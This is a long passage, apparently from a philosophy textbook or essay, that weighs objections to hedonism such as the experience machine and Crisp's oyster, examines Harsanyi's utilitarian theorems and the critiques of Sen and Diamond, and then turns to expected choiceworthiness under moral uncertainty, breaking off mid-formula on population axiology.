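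Weijers and Nicholls raise what they call the "freebie" problem, which an extra box would not solve. Someone could be 95 percent sure that hedonism is true but think there is a 5 percent chance that contact with reality is worth 20 units. If the two lives are equally pleasant, the real one has an expected advantage of $0.05 \times 20 = 1$ unit, so even this person should choose it. We therefore learn almost nothing about how much people value reality when they choose it without giving up any pleasure.

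### Two lives that feel the same

Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, thinks that critics of hedonism should stop asking what anyone would choose. Suppose Ana has a twin whose life feels exactly like hers from beginning to end. Ana writes a novel and has friends who love her. Her twin spends her whole life in an experience machine, where she only seems to do and have these things. Applied to the two of them, Lin's argument is:

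1. Ana's life is better for her than her twin's life is for her twin.
2. If hedonism is true, the two lives are equally good for the people who live them.
3. So hedonism is false.

Status quo bias is no longer an obvious explanation, because neither woman moves from one life to the other. Neither gives up any pleasure or abandons a family, and nobody has to trust an unfamiliar machine. The argument's first premise is also already about what is good for people, so the argument doesn't have to infer that from what they want.

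The freebie problem is less serious here too. A person who is 95 percent sure of hedonism should choose the real life in case hedonism is false, but she should say that the two lives are probably equally good. Weijers and Nicholls think that the question of which life to choose is usually equivalent to the question of which is better. That may be true for survey respondents, but someone who reflects carefully can distinguish the two.

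Hedonists have to reject the first premise. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that moral considerations distort our judgment, because a real life, unlike a life in a tank, contributes something to the world. This could explain why Ana's life seems better than her twin's, but it doesn't explain cases of deception, such as Hurka's man whose co-workers secretly ridicule him. In 1989 Nozick described a similar life, full of deceptions by critics, partner and children, and said few of us would wish it on our own children. Yet the person living it may do as much for the world as anyone else.

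Another hedonist, Matthew Silverstein, argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including our desire for things other than pleasure. If so, our attachment to reality is a by-product of our pursuit of happiness. Lin replies that pleasure could shape all our desires without being the only good, just as natural selection shaped our values without making reproduction the only good.

Sinhababu could dismiss the first premise as another unreliable moral intuition, but he would still need his disputed argument from introspection to support hedonism. Lin claims only that the comparison gives us *some* reason to reject hedonism. That seems right, since the premise is plausible and none of these explanations clearly discredits it, but strong enough arguments for hedonism could still outweigh that reason.

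### Malicious pleasures

Other cases concern pleasures that seem worthless or even bad. Suppose a torturer causes his victim 50 units of pain, and each spectator gets 10 units of pleasure. Five spectators' pleasure equals the victim's pain, so if a sixth watches, hedonic utilitarianism implies that the world is better than if nothing had happened. Most people think the spectators' enjoyment makes the torture worse.

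Utilitarians usually reply that people who learn to enjoy others' suffering tend to cause more of it, so we have good reason to discourage such pleasures. One of them, J. J. C. Smart, tested whether anything is wrong with the pleasure itself by imagining a universe with only one sentient being, who falsely believes that others are in agony and enjoys the thought. Smart considered this universe better than one in which the same being grieved over the imaginary victims. He thought that we recoil from the sadist's pleasure because real sadists do harm.

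A hedonist about welfare can also reply that the sadist's pleasure is good *for him* but makes the world no better. A hedonic utilitarian can't say this, because he adds everyone's pleasure to the total, whatever they take pleasure in. Sinhababu can call the sadist's delight inaccurate, but he still has to count it as good because he thinks that goodness is pleasure. Fred Feldman has suggested giving less value to pleasure taken in things that don't deserve it. This fits ordinary judgments better, but it adds a standard of what deserves to please people, which pleasure alone doesn't supply.

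### The oyster's life

Crisp devised a case that tests how hedonists measure a whole life. A soul waiting to be born can have the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music and enjoy himself greatly for 77 years. Or it can have the life of an oyster, which feels only a mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath, but can live as long as the soul likes. If each of Haydn's years contains 1,000 units of pleasure and each of the oyster's contains 1, the oyster's total overtakes Haydn's after 77,000 years. Many people would still choose Haydn's life, however long the oyster lived.

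Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures gives hedonists a possible answer. Nozick asks how much higher the higher pleasures are, and whether enough of a lower pleasure could outweigh them. If Haydn's pleasures count for a thousand times more than their intensity suggests, the oyster's total pleasure still overtakes his after 77 million years. If no amount of the oyster's pleasure could ever equal Haydn's, the utilitarian can't add the two kinds of pleasure in an ordinary sum and needs a different formula.

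A hedonist can instead accept that the oyster's life is better. Nobody can picture 77,000 years, let alone 77 million, and people who try probably imagine being bored, which the oyster never is. It is therefore reasonable to give the contrary intuition less weight, although this doesn't show that the oyster's life is better.

Doubts about totals also arise for lives of ordinary length. Nozick thinks most of us would prefer a life in which happiness steadily rises to one in which it steadily falls, even if the second contained slightly more happiness overall. The totals already include the pleasure of looking forward to better times and the displeasure of watching things get worse, so a hedonist can't use these feelings to explain the preference. Someone could therefore agree that only happiness matters in a life and still deny that a life is as good as the sum of its happy moments.

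In a 2021 experiment, Inglis described a future closer to the utilitarian's ideal world, in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that gives constant, heroin-like pleasure and no virtual reality. Only 5.3 percent of participants at a Chinese university called this a good future that we should want to achieve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that some may have imagined the machine as boring or disgusting, contrary to the description. Even so, if hedonic utilitarianism is true, this future may be close to the best one possible, and almost everyone in the study was wrong about it.

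### Is pleasure a single feeling?

The oyster case and the utilitarian formula both assume that pleasures lie on a common scale. But the taste of chocolate, the relief of putting down a heavy bag and the satisfaction of solving a hard problem feel very different, and many philosophers can find no feeling that all three share. If there isn't one, hedonism starts to look like a list of good experiences, and it is unclear what Ana would be adding up.

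Nozick defined a pleasure as a feeling that someone wants at least partly for its own felt qualities, whatever they are. This covers all three examples without requiring them to share a feeling. It also implies that a masochist who wants pain for how it feels is having a pleasure, which Nozick admitted was awkward. The bigger problem for hedonists is that the definition makes pleasure depend largely on what people want. Their theory becomes similar to a preference theory that counts only preferences about one's own experiences, and they have to explain why other preferences don't count.

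Crisp defends the idea that enjoyable experiences share a feeling by comparing it to color. Red and blue are both colors even though they share no further shade, and enjoyable experiences may all feel good in the same general sense. Shelly Kagan compares pleasantness to the volume of a sound. We can say whether a violin or a drum is louder, even though no shared note makes them loud. Kagan's comparison is more useful to a utilitarian because it treats pleasantness as a scale as well as a category.

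Feldman holds that pleasure is an attitude, so his view doesn't require a feeling common to all pleasures. Ana can take pleasure in the chocolate, the relief and the solution however different they feel. But if she adopts this view, she weakens the argument from introspection, which relied on pleasure having a felt tone.

### What Ana can do with these intuitions

Ana can keep the intuitions as data without giving them equal weight. The experiments are a good reason to discount her first reaction to Nozick's offer, and her reaction to the oyster may be unreliable too. Her judgment that her own life is better than her twin's is harder to dismiss. If she keeps it, she has to accept that something besides pleasure is good for people, which makes her theory less simple.

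She could instead explain the intuitions away. But status quo bias explains only her refusal to plug into the experience machine, difficulty with large numbers explains only her judgment about the oyster, and the link between sadism and harm explains only her judgment about malicious pleasures. She would need another explanation for her judgment about her twin. Evolution or widespread moral disagreement might account for all of these intuitions, but either could also discredit her belief that pleasure is good.

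Her remaining option is another single account of welfare. If welfare is getting what one wants, her twin's life is worse because the twin wanted real friends and never had any. However, some people would like to live in the machine, and on this theory they would be better off there. For this reason, Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions the common view that the case poses no problem for desire theories. Desire theories also face a version of the problem of malicious pleasures, because sadists want others to suffer.

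Feldman has proposed a theory closer to hedonism, on which a pleasure is worth more when the thing that pleases us is real. If Ana's life is worth $p$, her twin's is worth $t \times p$, where $t$ is less than 1. Lin doubts that this is still a form of hedonism. The theory is a single principle and implies, as Ana believes, that her own life is better, but she has to decide how much better. If $t = 0.9$, the twin has lost little by living in a tank, and if $t = 0$, her happiness was worth nothing to her. Two people could adopt this principle and agree about every case Ana has considered, but still disagree about whether a much happier life in the machine would be better than an ordinary one outside it.

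## Harsanyi's theorems and the case for adding up welfare

Whichever theory of welfare Ana accepts, she will have to weigh one person's welfare against another's. Utilitarians tell her to add up everyone's welfare, although nobody experiences the total. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves (2017) notes that Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad tendencies over everyone it affects, but never justified doing so. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add that Mill, Sidgwick and Richard Hare took summing for granted.

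Meanwhile, many economists had stopped adding up welfare because they doubted that anyone could measure it or compare it between people. Harsanyi revived the approach in a short 1953 note and then in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), arguing for it from assumptions about how to rank gambles.

### Measuring utility with gambles

Harsanyi used a scale that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had devised in the 1940s. Suppose Ana would rather spend a week at the sea than at home, and a week at home than in hospital. We can't tell from her ranking whether home is nearly as good as the sea or nearly as bad as the hospital. To find out, we can offer her a gamble between the sea and the hospital, and change the odds until the gamble seems exactly as good to her as a week at home. If that happens when the chance of the sea is 80 percent,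 we can give the hospital 0, the sea 100 and home 80.

This method gives consistent numbers if her ranking of gambles obeys three axioms:

1. *Ordering.* She can compare any two gambles, and if she ranks the sea above home and home above the hospital, she ranks the sea above the hospital.
2. *Continuity.* A small enough change in the odds never reverses a definite preference. So some chance of the sea, with the hospital as the alternative, is exactly as good as home.
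3. *Independence.* Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better. If she prefers the sea to home, she also prefers a coin toss between the sea and the hospital to one between home and the hospital.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a ranking obeys these axioms, there is a utility function $U$ that gives a gamble with outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$ the value

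$$U(p) = p_1U(x_1) + \dots + p_kU(x_k),$$

and ranks better gambles higher. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. But on every such scale, the step from hospital to home is four times as large as the step from home to the sea.

Harsanyi took the rankings to be people's preferences. Greaves instead reads them as rankings of what is better *for* each person. This reading suits hedonists because they don't think people always prefer what is best for them.

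### The aggregation theorem

Take a fixed group of $n$ people and all the gambles over some set of outcomes. The aggregation theorem has three premises:

1. For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms.
2. The ranking of gambles by how good they are overall obeys the axioms too.
3. If two gambles are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall.

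Economists call the third premise the Pareto principle. Let $U_1, \dots, U_n$ be utility functions for the individual rankings and $W$ one for the overall ranking. Then there are positive weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and a constant $b$ such that, for every gamble $p$,

$$W(p) = a_1U_1(p) + \dots + a_nU_n(p) + b.$$

The premises include no rule for trading one person's gain against another's loss, but the conclusion sets a rate for every such trade. Suppose it is equally good overall for Ana to have 10 units of utility and a stranger 0, or the other way round. By independence, a coin toss between these outcomes is just as good as either. The toss gives each person an expected utility of 5, which is as good for each of them as getting 5 for certain. By the Pareto principle, the toss is therefore exactly as good overall as giving them both 5, so (5, 5) is no better than (10, 0). Anyone who thinks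 the equal outcome is better, when the numbers are utilities of this kind, has to reject a premise.

The general proof follows the same path. By the Pareto principle, a gamble's overall value depends only on the list of everyone's expected utilities. Let $F$ be the function that turns this list into an overall value. If we mix two gambles, we mix their lists in the same proportions, and since $W$ is also an expected utility, we mix their overall values too. So for any two lists $u$ and $v$ and any probability $\lambda$,

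$$F(\lambda u + (1-\lambda)v) = \lambda F(u) + (1-\lambda)F(v).$$

Only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property. The weights are positive because it is better overall if one person gains and nobody else loses.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi's other theorem concerns someone who doesn't know who she is. If a poor man recommends a distribution of income that favors the poor, we can't tell whether he is being impartial. If he didn't know how much he earned, or anything else about himself that might bias him, we would have less reason to suspect him.

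Harsanyi imagined an observer with an equal chance of being each member of society, with that person's circumstances and tastes. Her ranking of gambles obeys the axioms, and so does each member's. If she were certain to be a particular person, she would rank gambles just as that person does. Harsanyi also assumed that one gamble is better for society than another if and only if she would prefer it while ignorant of who she will be. Since she has a $1/n$ chance of being each person, her expected utility is

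$$W(p) = \frac{1}{n}\big(U_1(p) + \dots + U_n(p)\big).$$

Her chances are equal because of Laplace's principle that someone with no reason to think one possibility likelier than another should treat them as equally likely. Rawls, who put his choosers behind a "veil of ignorance", rejected both these equal chances and the use of expected utility. He thought the choosers should make the worst position as good as possible. Suppose three people could have utilities of 9, 3 and 3, or of 4 each. Harsanyi's observer picks the unequal society because its average is 5 instead of 4, while Rawls's choosers pick the equal one.

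Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, describe several other difficulties. An observer who sets aside all her own preferences seems to have given up her identity, so it is unclear whose judgment we are consulting. She also has to know what it would be like to have anyone else's tastes, and Alice can only partly imagine what it was like to be Cleopatra. If observers choose their own probabilities of being each person, they will give people different weights, and we will need a way to choose between those weightings. One could insist on equal chances because everyone matters equally, but then equal weight is a premise of the argument, and the observer's ignorance adds little to it.

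### Is utility the same as welfare?

The economist Amartya Sen objected that even if Harsanyi's premises are true, they don't establish utilitarianism. Utilitarians add up welfare, and Harsanyi had shown only how to add up numbers that describe how people rank gambles. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, Weymark (1991) described the theorems as results about "weighted utilitarian" rules, but he shared Sen's doubts about whether the numbers measure welfare.

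Suppose Ana prefers $500 for certain to a coin toss between $1,000 and nothing. Then her utility rises more between $0 and $500 than between $500 and $1,000. According to Mongin and Pivato, this only restates her choice and doesn't show that the first $500 does her more good. She might benefit equally from each $500 and simply dislike risk.

Now suppose that welfare has a scale of its own, and that everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. A coin toss between a welfare of 36 and a welfare of 0 is then exactly as good for a person as a certain 9, although its average is 18. Ana has to choose between two outcomes for two people:

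| Welfare levels | Utilities | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 16 | 4 and 4 | 32 | 8 |
| 36 and 1 | 6 and 1 | 37 | 7 |

A utilitarian who adds up welfare prefers the unequal outcome. If Ana follows Harsanyi's formula with equal weights, she adds up square roots of welfare, which favors the worse off, so she prefers the equal outcome, as a prioritarian might. So someone could accept the aggregation theorem and remain a prioritarian.

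Sen therefore called it "primarily a representation theorem". Weymark added that we could replace Ana's utility function with its cube and still rank every gamble in the same order. We would lose only the convenience of calculating a gamble's value by averaging. If we did this for everyone, overall value would no longer be a weighted sum of the new numbers.

Harsanyi thought that if Sen agreed that society should maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities, then refusing to call those utilities "welfare" only hid that Sen was a utilitarian. Sen had already explained, in an imagined dialogue, that his welfare numbers came from introspection and that he didn't expect anyone to infer them from his behavior.

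Sen's objection shows that utility *may* differ from welfare. Mongin and Pivato complain that some critics write as if it *does* differ, which would need a separate argument.

### What fixes the welfare scale?

Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning where numbers such as 16, 36 and 1 could come from. She imagines someone moving cube-shaped packages who asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no answer until we decide whether "twice as big" means twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. Everyone can already tell which of two packages is bigger, but that doesn't determine what "twice as big" means.

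Greaves suggests that "welfare" was unclear in a similar way before decision theory, and she calls the dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup". People could say which of two lives went better, and that $100 does more for a poor person than a rich one, but their use of the word didn't settle how many times more. If she is right, Harsanyi was free to make the word precise by adopting the scale that comes from gambles. On that scale, the two people in the example have welfare levels of 4 and 4, or of 6 and 1, and the sums no longer disagree.

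For the example to work, Sen has to say what the other scale measures. Greaves considers three possibilities. We could count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states. We could use whatever quantity in the brain turns out to underlie happiness, such as how often certain neurons fire. Or we could divide welfare into components, such as health and education, and look for a scale on which they add up. This works only if each component contributes to welfare independently of the others, which she finds implausible for the components in her example.

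Greaves doubts that a count of happiness levels would measure what matters. There might be many more levels between two very happy states than between two miserable ones, even if people would ordinarily judge the two differences equally large. The scale built from gambles avoids this problem, because the size of a step depends on how much risk is worth taking to gain it. But her view about the meaning of "welfare" is tentative. Earlier, in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) considered a different defense of Harsanyi, by John Broome and Mathias Risse. He conceded that they had noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he was not convinced by their case for using it to measure welfare.

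Greaves's reply suits hedonists least, because their theory offers the most obvious candidates for another scale. If pleasures have felt intensities, as Kagan's comparison with loudness suggests, then one pleasure could be 36 times as intense as another even if no one ever gambled. Greaves accepts that the critics would have a point if "welfare" definitely referred to such a scale. A hedonist can avoid the problem by giving up felt intensities and measuring pleasures by the risks worth taking for them. But then Ana couldn't find out how large a pleasure is just by attending to it, and introspection would contribute less to utilitarianism than its defenders hoped.

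### What a utilitarian has to believe about gambles

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, take the opposite approach and start with the independent welfare scale Sen asked for. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks risk-free outcomes by total welfare, and assume she can extend this ranking to gambles without violating the axioms or the Pareto principle. Under some technical conditions, they prove that each person's utility must then match their welfare, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

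The square-root example illustrates why. By the aggregation theorem, the utilitarian's ranking has to follow $a_1\sqrt{w_1} + a_2\sqrt{w_2}$ for some positive weights, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two people's welfare levels. She thinks (36, 1) is better than (16, 16), because 37 is more than 32, so

$$6a_1 + a_2 > 4a_1 + 4a_2, \quad \text{or} \quad 2a_1 > 3a_2.$$

She must also think that (1, 36) is better than (16, 16), so $2a_2 > 3a_1$. The first inequality requires $a_1$ to be the larger weight and the second requires $a_2$ to be larger, so no weights satisfy both. If she accepts the axioms and the Pareto principle, she has to deny that utility is the square root of welfare. She has to say that a coin toss between 36 and 0 is as good for a person as a certain 18, and that a person who would accept a certain 9 instead of the toss is being too cautious for their own good.

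Once utility matches welfare, anyone else whose overall ranking satisfies Harsanyi's premises must also maximize a weighted sum of welfare. This answers Sen if we grant his assumption that welfare has a definite scale apart from gambles, which Greaves doubts. It won't persuade a prioritarian, who can say that utility really is the square root of welfare and that the calculation only shows that utilitarians can't rank gambles sensibly. Fleurbaey and Mongin set out to show that the theorem is relevant to utilitarianism. They don't claim to have refuted the prioritarian, and they leave open whether the theorem's premises are true.

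### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond criticized the premise that the overall ranking should obey the axioms. Suppose two patients, A and B, need the only dose of a medicine, and either would gain 1 unit of utility from it. A doctor can toss a coin for it or give it to A.

| | Heads: A, B | Tails: A, B | Expected utility: A, B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss for the dose | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | ½, ½ | 1 |
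| Give it to A | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |

On Harsanyi's formula with equal weights, the two policies are equally good. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives B a "fair shake". If giving the dose to A is just as good as giving it to B, independence implies that a toss between them can't be better than either. Mark Machina later gave the example of a mother who has one present for two children and would rather draw lots than choose between them.

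Harsanyi answered that people who make choices for society should be as rational as anyone else. Sen pointed out that this assumes rationality requires the axioms, which is what Diamond had questioned. Harsanyi also argued that B had already had a fair chance in the "great lottery of life", since he might have been A. B is unlikely to find this consoling, and according to Mongin and Pivato, Grant and colleagues (2010) formalized his complaint by letting an observer treat a chance of being somebody else differently from a chance of getting something as a particular person.

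People who share Diamond's intuition still have to decide whether they care about equal chances or equal results. Adler and Sanchirico compared giving one person 3 units of welfare and another person 1 for certain with tossing a coin to decide which of them gets 4 and which gets nothing. The toss gives them equal chances but always ends in greater inequality. Adler and Sanchirico thought that policymakers should care about the results.

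But caring about equal results can conflict with the Pareto principle. Suppose one policy leaves A and B with 9 and 81 units of welfare if a fair coin lands heads, and with 81 and 9 if it lands tails. Another leaves them with 25 and 64 if it lands heads, and with 64 and 25 if it lands tails. Both prefer the first policy, since it gives each of them an expected 45 units rather than 44.5. But an observer who adds the square roots of their welfare, to favor the worse off, will prefer the second policy's result however the coin lands, because $5 + 8$ is more than $3 + 9$. She must either overrule both of them or choose a policy whose result she is certain to think worse.

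Both views have a drawback. The egalitarian may have to choose a policy that gives everyone it affects a worse prospect. The utilitarian has to treat favoritism as no worse than a fair toss when nobody's welfare suffers from it. She can reply that open favoritism usually causes resentment, but the utilities in Diamond's case already include any resentment B feels.

### Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

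People may all want the same thing because they disagree about what will happen, and this casts doubt on the Pareto principle even where it seems hardest to dispute. Suppose Ana and her brother own a field together and can sign a contract. If they sign, Ana will gain 10 units of utility and her brother will lose 20 in a dry summer, and the reverse will happen in a wet one. Ana is 90 percent sure that the summer will be dry, and her brother is 90 percent sure that it will be wet. Each therefore expects to gain $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7$ units, so both want to sign, even though they will lose 10 units between them whatever the weather.

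Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". It can't arise in Harsanyi's original theorems, where everyone uses the same probabilities, as people do at a roulette table. In 1995 Mongin examined what happens when people have their own probabilities. He used Leonard Savage's theory, which derives both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences. Suppose two people and an observer all obey Savage's axioms, the Pareto principle holds, and the two people agree about at least one choice. Mongin proved that if the two people's utility functions differ, their probabilities must be identical. So when people differ in both their tastes and their beliefs, as they usually do, Harsanyi's premises contradict each other.

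Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) tried to repair the principle by applying it only to prospects that depend on events to which everyone gives the same probability. The observer's utility for outcomes is then again a weighted sum of everyone else's, and the observer's probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. The restricted principle no longer applies to the contract, since Ana and her brother disagree about the weather.

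But Mongin and Pivato found that people can agree about the odds and still both be wrong. Suppose Ana and her brother think there is a 49 percent chance that a key is in the kitchen, a 49 percent chance that it is in the car and a 2 percent chance that it is in the garden. She privately learns that it isn't in the car, and he privately learns that it isn't in the kitchen. Each is now 96 percent sure that the key isn't in the garden, so both would bet against the garden. But their combined information implies that the key is there.

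A utilitarian can avoid these problems by following Greaves and taking the rankings to describe what is better for each person on the best available evidence. Everyone's ranking then uses the same probabilities. But the principle no longer requires respecting people's unanimous wishes. For example, Ana and her brother both want to sign, and the utilitarian would tell them that they shouldn't.

### Theorems with weaker assumptions

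Other theorists have tried to reach Harsanyi's conclusion from weaker assumptions. If Ana cannot compare a year of friendship with a great discovery, her ranking violates the ordering axiom. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon showed that a version of the aggregation theorem still holds when rankings have such gaps, with each ranking represented by a set of utility functions instead of one.

*Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* assumes none of the expected utility axioms. It allows for goods that can't be compared, imprecise probabilities, and goods that are infinitely more valuable than others. Someone who thinks that no amount of an oyster's pleasure could equal Haydn's violates continuity, which is one of those axioms, so Harsanyi's theorems don't apply to her, but the paper's theorem could.

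Weakening other assumptions leads away from the utilitarian sum. When Grant and colleagues let the observer treat chances of being somebody differently from chances of getting something, they obtained

$$W(p) = f_1(U_1(p)) + \dots + f_n(U_n(p)),$$

where each $f_i$ is some increasing function. If the observer prefers risks about what happens to risks about who she will be, these functions can give extra weight to people with low expected utilities. The formula still adds something up across people, but a prioritarian could accept it.

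Epstein and Segal (1992) kept the Pareto principle and expected utility for individuals, but allowed the observer to prefer a fair toss. Their formula can include squares and products of people's utilities. For example, $U_A + U_B + U_AU_B$ assigns Diamond's toss a value of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 = 1.25$ and favoring A a value of 1. The case for a simple sum therefore depends on applying independence to the overall ranking. Diamond's example is one of the better reasons to doubt that we should.

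### What the theorems leave open

Harsanyi's premises concern rankings of gambles, so they don't specify what makes a life go well. A hedonist can use them if pleasures and pains determine which gambles are better for people. So can someone who thinks that friendship and knowledge matter too. Harsanyi himself interpreted the rankings as preferences, which makes the result a preference theory. A utilitarian can use the theorems to defend adding up welfare, but they give no reason to count only pleasure and pain as welfare.

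The aggregation theorem also doesn't give everyone equal weight. Ana could count her own welfare five times as much as anyone else's and still satisfy every premise. Harsanyi recognized this gap in 1955 and later proposed choosing the units so that all the weights are equal. But we can always do that without changing how much the formula favors Ana. If her weight is 5, we can multiply her utilities by 5 and call her weight 1. Equal weights are meaningful only if we can already compare her units with a stranger's, and the impartial observer theorem needs such comparisons too. Later theorists have derived equal weights by adding an axiom of anonymity, on which it makes no difference who has which level of welfare, but a person who favors herself will reject that axiom.

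A rational egoist can accept all of Harsanyi's premises. He can agree about what he would choose if he didn't know who he was, without taking that as a reason to give up his own good. Even for someone who cares about the overall good, the theorems only rank outcomes and don't establish a duty to choose the best one.

Finally, both theorems assume a fixed population, for which total and average welfare always rank outcomes in the same way. When population size varies, the rankings can differ. For example, 10 million people at welfare level 8 have a higher average but a lower total than 15 million at level 6. If the observer is sure to exist whichever population she chooses, her welfare will be 8 in the smaller population and 6 in the larger, so she prefers the smaller population. Suppose instead that she has an equal chance of being any of 15 million possible people, 5 million of whom will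 never exist if she chooses the smaller population. If never existing counts as 0, her expected welfare is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 8 \approx 5.3$ with the smaller population and 6 with the larger, so she prefers the larger population. Harsanyi's axioms don't determine which of these gambles she faces, or whether never existing should count as 0.

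## Acting under moral uncertainty

Ana could work through all these arguments and still be only 10 percent confident in total utilitarianism. She might have to act on it anyway. People insure their homes without expecting a fire, because a fire would cost them much more than the premium. If the same reasoning applies to moral uncertainty, people could end up acting like utilitarians without believing in utilitarianism.

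### Expected choiceworthiness

The philosophers MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a rule for such cases. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. Ana's credence in a theory is how confident she is in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $c_j$ is her credence in theory $j$, and $CW_j(a)$ is the choiceworthiness of option $a$ on that theory, then the option's expected choiceworthiness is

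$$EC(a) = \sum_j c_j \, CW_j(a).$$

They argue that she should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, provided that the different theories' numbers are comparable. Suppose she divides her credence between a common-sense theory and total utilitarianism:

| | Common sense (90%) | Total utilitarianism (10%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 0 | 9 |
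| Option B | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |

She should choose B, although she is 90 percent sure that A is better. With these numbers, B wins whenever her credence in utilitarianism is above about 1 percent.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord support the rule with the case of Susan, who is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. One of her options is extremely wrong if it matters and fine if it doesn't, a second is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong either way. The third option seems the sensible choice, even though Susan is certain that it is wrong. If she considered only how likely each option was to be right, she could never choose it.

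Probabilities can guide decisions under moral uncertainty even though moral truths, unlike house fires, are not matters of chance. The digits of π are not matters of chance either, but if you haven't worked out the thousandth digit, you should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is a 7. People also can't always tell whether their uncertainty is moral or empirical. Someone may be sure that it is wrong to eat a person and unsure whether chickens are persons, without knowing whether her doubt concerns chickens' minds or the meaning of "person". It would be strange if she had to find out before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

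The formula needs separate values for how confident Ana is in a theory and how much is at stake if it is true. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that this is a problem for anti-realists who think moral judgments express desires, because the strength of a desire can't represent both. It may be less of a problem for other anti-realists. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, suggests that an anti-realist can replace the realist's idea of the correct moral view with the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. Ana's 10 percent would then be her estimate of the chance that ideal reflection would make her a utilitarian.

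### Comparing value across theories

If we rescale each theory so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1, A wins by 0.9 to 0.1, though both theories still rank the two options as before. Like the utilities in Harsanyi's theorems, a theory's scores have no natural unit, so we can't tell from them whether the common-sense theory's 10 is a hundredth of the utilitarian's 1,000 or a hundred times as much. Some philosophers conclude that no such comparison is possible, and if they are right, Ana can't use the formula.

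Sometimes the content of the theories suggests an exchange rate. Suppose Ana used to give her daughter's welfare five times the weight of a stranger's, and is now evenly split between that view and impartiality. She can give her daughter 10 units of welfare or a stranger 20. On her old view, the daughter's gain is worth 50 and the stranger's 20. On the impartial view, the stranger's gain is worth twice the daughter's, but there are two ways to fill in the numbers:

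- Her daughter matters only as much as strangers did on the old view. The gains are then worth 10 and 20, and helping her daughter wins by 30 to 20 in expectation.
- Strangers matter as much as her daughter did on the old view. The gains are then worth 50 and 100, and helping the stranger wins by 60 to 50.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss a similar case and think the answer depends on what drew the person to impartiality. If she liked its simplicity, she should favor the version on which her daughter matters less, but if she noticed how arbitrary it is that she is related to some people and not others, she should favor the one on which strangers matter more. Ana reasoned the second way, so her doubts about partiality give her a stronger reason to help strangers than a taste for simplicity would.

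Two theories often have too little in common for this. Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same range, as in the rescaling from 0 to 1. But suppose someone has 99 percent credence in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing is worse than forcing ten billion people to live in agony, and 1 percent in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If the ranges are equal, a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. She therefore shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her credence in the prohibition were only 0.000001 percent.

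MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer variance normalization for theories that we can't otherwise compare. This method aims to give equally credible theories "equal say" over what the agent does. For each theory, we subtract the average score from each option's score and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. A strict prohibition puts nearly every option at the top or bottom of its scale, so giving it the same spread as other theories shrinks its range.

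This works poorly if we rescale the theories separately for each choice. With only two options, each theory's scores become 1 and −1, so no choice can matter more than another on any theory. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* therefore recommends equalizing the spread of the theories' scores across all the choices an agent might face. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 on the common-sense theory and 50 on total utilitarianism. Then A's advantage is worth $0.9 \times 10/5 = 1.8$ and B's is worth $0.1 \times 1{,}000/50 = 2$, so B wins. If the utilitarian standard deviation is 100, B's advantage falls to 1 and A wins. Utilitarianism can still decide the choice, but only when the stakes are unusually high by utilitarian standards.

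Hardly anyone could estimate these standard deviations. The paper presents its method as an account of which choice is correct, not as a procedure for people to follow, and recommends it only tentatively. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online post by someone who worked with Ord and MacAskill on the problem, says the work failed in a certain sense.

### Why large populations favor adding

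The exchange rate between theories matters less when enough people are at stake. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, consider an agent who doesn't know how the value of an outcome depends on the number of people in it. They assume that she ranks outcomes by their expected value across theories, and that an exchange rate between the theories exists and stays the same as the population grows. The theories they consider include the total view, the average view, views on which extra people add less and less value, and views that count only people who already exist or who will exist whatever we do. They set aside theories that rank outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another, leave some outcomes incomparable, or rank them in a circle.

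Suppose the agent can add one person with a welfare of 2 to a population of $n$ people whose average is 8. On the total view this makes things better by 2, however large $n$ is. On the average view it makes things worse by $6/(n+1)$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. If she has 1 percent credence in the total view and 99 percent in the average view, and treats their units as equal, she should prefer to add the person when

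$$0.01 \times 2 > 0.99 \times \frac{6}{n+1},$$

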